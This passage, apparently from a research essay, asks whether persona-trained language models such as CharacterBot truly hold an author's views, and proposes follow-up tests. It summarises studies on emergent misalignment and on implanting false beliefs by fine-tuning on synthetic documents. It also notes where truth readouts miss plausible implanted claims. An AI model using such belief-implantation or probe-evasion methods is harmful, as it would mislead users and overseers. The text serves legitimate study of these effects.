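2. A teacher model answers questions with the constitution in view, and the model in training answers them without it. Training then makes the teacher's answers more likely and the other model's own answers less likely.
3. The partly trained model writes about its own character and values and holds conversations with itself. Developers then fine-tune it on this material.

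Maiya and colleagues wanted to change a chatbot's manner more than the content of its answers. Sturgeon and colleagues wrote constitutions for their 15 historical personas that covered worldview as well as voice.

They also compared the personas with models that showed emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour (here, giving bad medical advice) makes a model behave badly on unrelated subjects. The table gives the results for Llama 3.3 70B. For the two persona methods, it covers the false beliefs of the persona's era. For emergent misalignment, the behavioural figures cover many kinds of false claim, and the readout shift covers denials of historical atrocities and praise for the people responsible.

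| Training | Defended when challenged | Reasoned from the claim | Shift in truth readout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persona fine-tuning | 14% | 35% | +0.05 |
| Open Character Training | 62% | 70% | +0.12 |
| Emergent misalignment | 56% | 82% | +0.28 |

Open Character Training appears to change the model at least as deeply as emergent misalignment does on the challenge test, but the readout suggests a smaller change. On the pattern account, the character-trained Darwin comes fairly close to believing in the aether, at least while the persona prompt is in place. Someone who requires a matching internal state could reasonably call this a partial belief or withhold judgement.

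The size of the readout shift for Open Character Training is uncertain. Elsewhere in the paper, the same 0.12 measures how far the era's beliefs rose relative to matched claims that the persona rejected, and it comes from a different layer of the network than the 0.28. At the layer used for emergent misalignment, this relative shift was 0.20 when the researchers retrained the readout on each new model, 0.04 when they used the original model's readout, and 0.39 when they kept the original readout's direction but rescaled its scores for the new model. All these shifts are in the same direction, but their sizes vary too much to say precisely how far the model's beliefs changed.

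Behaviour gives clearer evidence that training changed the model. Llama with Open Character Training denied modern truths 37.5 percentage points more often than the original model. The method had a weaker effect on Qwen 3 8B, which defended 42 per cent of era beliefs and reasoned from 54 per cent. A smaller model such as CharacterBot might therefore gain less from it.

A high defence rate can also reflect stubbornness. The misaligned models defended all sorts of falsehoods, including simple factual errors like placing Paris in Germany. The matched claims, which the persona would have rejected, control for this. With Open Character Training, Llama defended 62 per cent of its era beliefs and 13.5 per cent of the matched claims, a difference of about 49 percentage points. With ordinary fine-tuning, the difference was about 14 points.

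### From the aether to an essayist's opinions

These results concern factual beliefs, but most of what matters in Lu Xun's work is argument. When a model playing Darwin stops defending the aether, it reverts to what it learned from a vast number of modern texts. Few texts directly contradict Lu Xun's claim that stagnant literature reflects the absence of revolution, so CharacterBot might defend that claim more often than Llama defended the aether simply because it had learned no strong alternative.

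The training data also differ. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the 300 answers for each fine-tuned persona from a short description, so Llama learned Claude's idea of Darwin. Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o write CharacterBot's reference answers, but they also trained CharacterBot on Lu Xun's own writing. Lu Xun's reasons might give CharacterBot more to say against an objection. Nobody seems to have tested whether training on an author's own arguments produces firmer commitment than training on another model's imitation of them.

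### How researchers implant a belief

Training can make a model rely on something false even without a persona. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tried to implant false claims in Llama 3.3 70B, such as that people normally bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. In their most successful method, a language model wrote documents set in a world where the claim was true, including news articles and textbooks. They then trained Llama on 40,000 of these documents, mixed with the same number of ordinary web pages.

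Besides asking the model for the oven temperature, they had it write software for a smart oven and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how long the ovens last. Another model argued against the claim over four turns. In a harsher test, they told Llama that its recent training had included something false and asked what it "actually" believed. Most implanted claims persisted, except those that plainly contradicted basic knowledge.

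With a persuasive prompt, by contrast, Llama used the prompted claim in related tasks but often abandoned it under pressure. The difference between using a claim and standing by it matters when testing alignment with Lu Xun's ideas, because a model could apply his argument to a new case and still drop it at the first objection.

Some beliefs were also firm in one setting and absent in another. A model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law in physics problems, but could identify it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. The pattern account fits such cases fairly well because it allows a belief to be partial or limited to certain situations. The cases are harder to describe if a belief is a single internal state that is either present or absent.

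The readout results from this study differ from those for the historical personas. Slocum and colleagues found that an ordinary truth readout scored most prompted claims as true, although the model later abandoned them. Sturgeon and colleagues found that prompting changed the readout little, wherever the statement appeared in the conversation. The prompts may explain the difference. A prompt that gives the model reasons to believe cakes bake at 450°F asserts that claim, while "You are Charles Darwin" only assigns a role. Whatever the cause, a readout that scores a claim as true does not by itself show that the model holds a stable belief.

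Slocum and colleagues also trained a stricter readout to separate implanted falsehoods from truths. It caught most of the falsehoods but missed the most plausible ones, such as invented news from after the model's training data ended. The model has no earlier knowledge that conflicts with such news, and it may have none that conflicts with an opinion from an obscure essay. The same readout may therefore not work equally well on all of Lu Xun's views.

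CharacterBot's training on the essays resembles the document method, but the documents about cakes assert that 450°F is normal, while CharacterBot's paraphrases say that Lu Xun pointed something out. A model can learn that he made a point without accepting it. Slocum and colleagues also found that implanted facts influenced other tasks more when the model trained on varied documents than when it trained on paraphrases of a single description. CharacterBot had one essay and one paraphrase for each argument. These differences make it more likely that CharacterBot knows Lu Xun's views than that it holds them, though nobody has run the comparison. Slocum and colleagues studied isolated facts and left beliefs about values to future work.

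### An outlook from harmless facts

A model can also take on a person's outlook without seeing any of his opinions. Berczi, Kim and colleagues (*In context learning alone can induce weird generalisation*, 2026) gave models harmless facts about Adolf Hitler in the first person, such as a birthplace near the German border or a taste in music. No single fact identified him. After about six facts, Llama 3.3 70B identified itself as Hitler much more often, and by 15 it did so almost every time.

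Its opinions changed too. Its answers to 38 questions about subjects such as ethics and daily life were rated from 0 to 100 on how well they fitted the values expected of an assistant, and the rating fell from about 91 to 74. None of the facts in the prompt was a political or moral statement, so the opinions must have come from what the model had already learned about him.

The effect seems to depend on how much the model has learned about the person. In the experiment by Sturgeon and colleagues, 32 biographical facts made Llama identify itself as the persona about half the time on average. The rate was 80 to 100 per cent for some famous people and zero for some obscure ones. Lu Xun is famous enough that a Chinese model might well identify him from his years at medical school in Japan and his turn to literature.

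Berczi and colleagues describe this as largely role-play, because the models often infer that the user wants them to adopt a character. Fine-tuning on similar facts was harder to undo. They trained GPT-4.1 on 90 facts about Hitler, then gave it examples in which the speaker was plainly an AI. These examples restored 68 per cent of the lost rating after two passes through the training data, but only 14 per cent after five. A persona can therefore persist without necessarily changing what the model represents as true, and Berczi and colleagues say they do not yet have a clear way to tell when role-play becomes something more.

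This suggests a simple control for an author test. A tester could give the original Qwen ten facts about Lu Xun's life, none about his opinions, and then ask it the 191 questions. If its score rose as much as CharacterBot's did, knowing what kind of man he was would be enough to answer most of the questions. CharacterBot's correct answers to questions where the facts made no difference would be better evidence that it had learned particular arguments from the essays.

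### Following up one answer

These methods can make a single question about Lu Xun a much more searching test. For example, one question is why Chinese literature had not changed, and the keyed answer is that there was no revolution and progress behind it. If a model answers differently, the tester can write the keyed answer into the conversation as the model's own reply, as Sturgeon and colleagues did. The tester should then ask each follow-up question in a fresh copy of that conversation, so that one question does not give away the answer to another.

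| Follow-up | Possible wording | A reply that fits Lu Xun's argument |
|---|---|---|
| Objection | The old government has fallen. Surely that was a revolution, whatever the novelists are writing? | Perhaps it was one in politics, but the unchanged literature suggests that it did not go very deep |
| Consequence | A rich patron is offering prizes for bold new novels. Will they transform our literature? | Probably not, while society stays as it is |
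| New case | A city has a new mayor and new street names, but its theatres put on the same plays to the same applause. What do you make of the city? | The change may be superficial |
| Outside the persona | Answer as yourself and not as any character. Had Chinese literature really failed to change in Lu Xun's day, and if so, why? | It had, because there had been no real revolution behind it |

Unlike "Many experts disagree," the objection includes a reason that the model can answer. A model that keeps its position when given no reason to change it may only be repeating it. The marking rules would also need to change. Under the rules that Sturgeon and colleagues used, a judge could easily class Lu Xun's own concession about politics as hedging and fail the most faithful reply. The judge should instead check whether the model keeps Lu Xun's inference from literature to society.

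As a control, the tester could present one of the wrong options as the model's earlier reply, such as the claim that revolutionaries dislike literature, and then object that many revolutionaries write poems. If CharacterBot defends this claim as firmly as the answer marked correct, it is defending whatever it appears to have said. Fifty runs of each version would give a margin of error of about 14 percentage points for a rate near 50 per cent, which is enough to detect a large difference.

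The four original options lead to different answers to the question about prizes, even though it does not mention revolution. If writers lacked passion, money and recognition might encourage them. If old-school figures had too much influence, prizes for bold novels might weaken that influence. If literature reflects the condition of society, prizes should achieve little. Many sensible people would doubt that prizes work anyway, so the model's reason has to count for more than its prediction, and the original Qwen should answer the same question for comparison.

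The theatre question requires the model to use the arts as evidence about society, but doesn't mention novels or China. As with the Rawls and Nozick test, somebody has to decide which answers follow from the argument. Lu Xun might have thought that theatre audiences were more conservative than readers, and a reply that gave such a reason would deserve credit.

The question outside the persona is the hardest to mark, because a well-informed assistant may reject its premise. It could point out that writers of the period adopted the vernacular and produced new kinds of fiction, with Lu Xun's own stories among the leading examples. That would be good literary history, but also evidence that the model does not share his view. If CharacterBot gave this answer after passing the other three follow-ups, it would have performed his argument skilfully without using it to form its own judgement.

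CharacterBot may be hard to get out of character, because its training taught it that "you" usually means Lu Xun. A tester could give it a task in which its opinion matters instead of asking for the opinion directly, much as Slocum and colleagues asked for oven software. For example, it could mark a pupil's essay arguing that a country's novels are no evidence of whether its revolution was real. If the model holds Lu Xun's view, it should find fault with the argument even when the instructions do not mention him, whereas there is no particular reason to expect an objection from a model that merely knows the view.

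Not everyone would accept this as the deciding test. If Chalmers is right that we talk to an entity tied to one conversation, the assistant marking the essay is a different quasi-agent from the "Lu Xun" who defended the argument, so its disagreement would not show that "Lu Xun" lacked the quasi-belief. It would still show that the model as a whole does not hold the view, and most people would assume that it did if they were told that CharacterBot shares Lu Xun's opinions.

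A truth readout could add evidence about the model's internal state if the comparison controlled for the claims' initial plausibility. Researchers could pair Lu Xun's claims with Liang Shiqiu's claims on the same subjects, then train one copy of Qwen on each man's essays in the same way. If training on Lu Xun's essays raised the readout's scores for his claims relative to Liang's, and training on Liang's essays lowered them, initial plausibility could not explain the difference, because both copies would start from the same model and be tested on the same claims. Researchers would still need to test the readout on opinions before relying on it, since Sturgeon and colleagues trained theirs on plain statements of fact.
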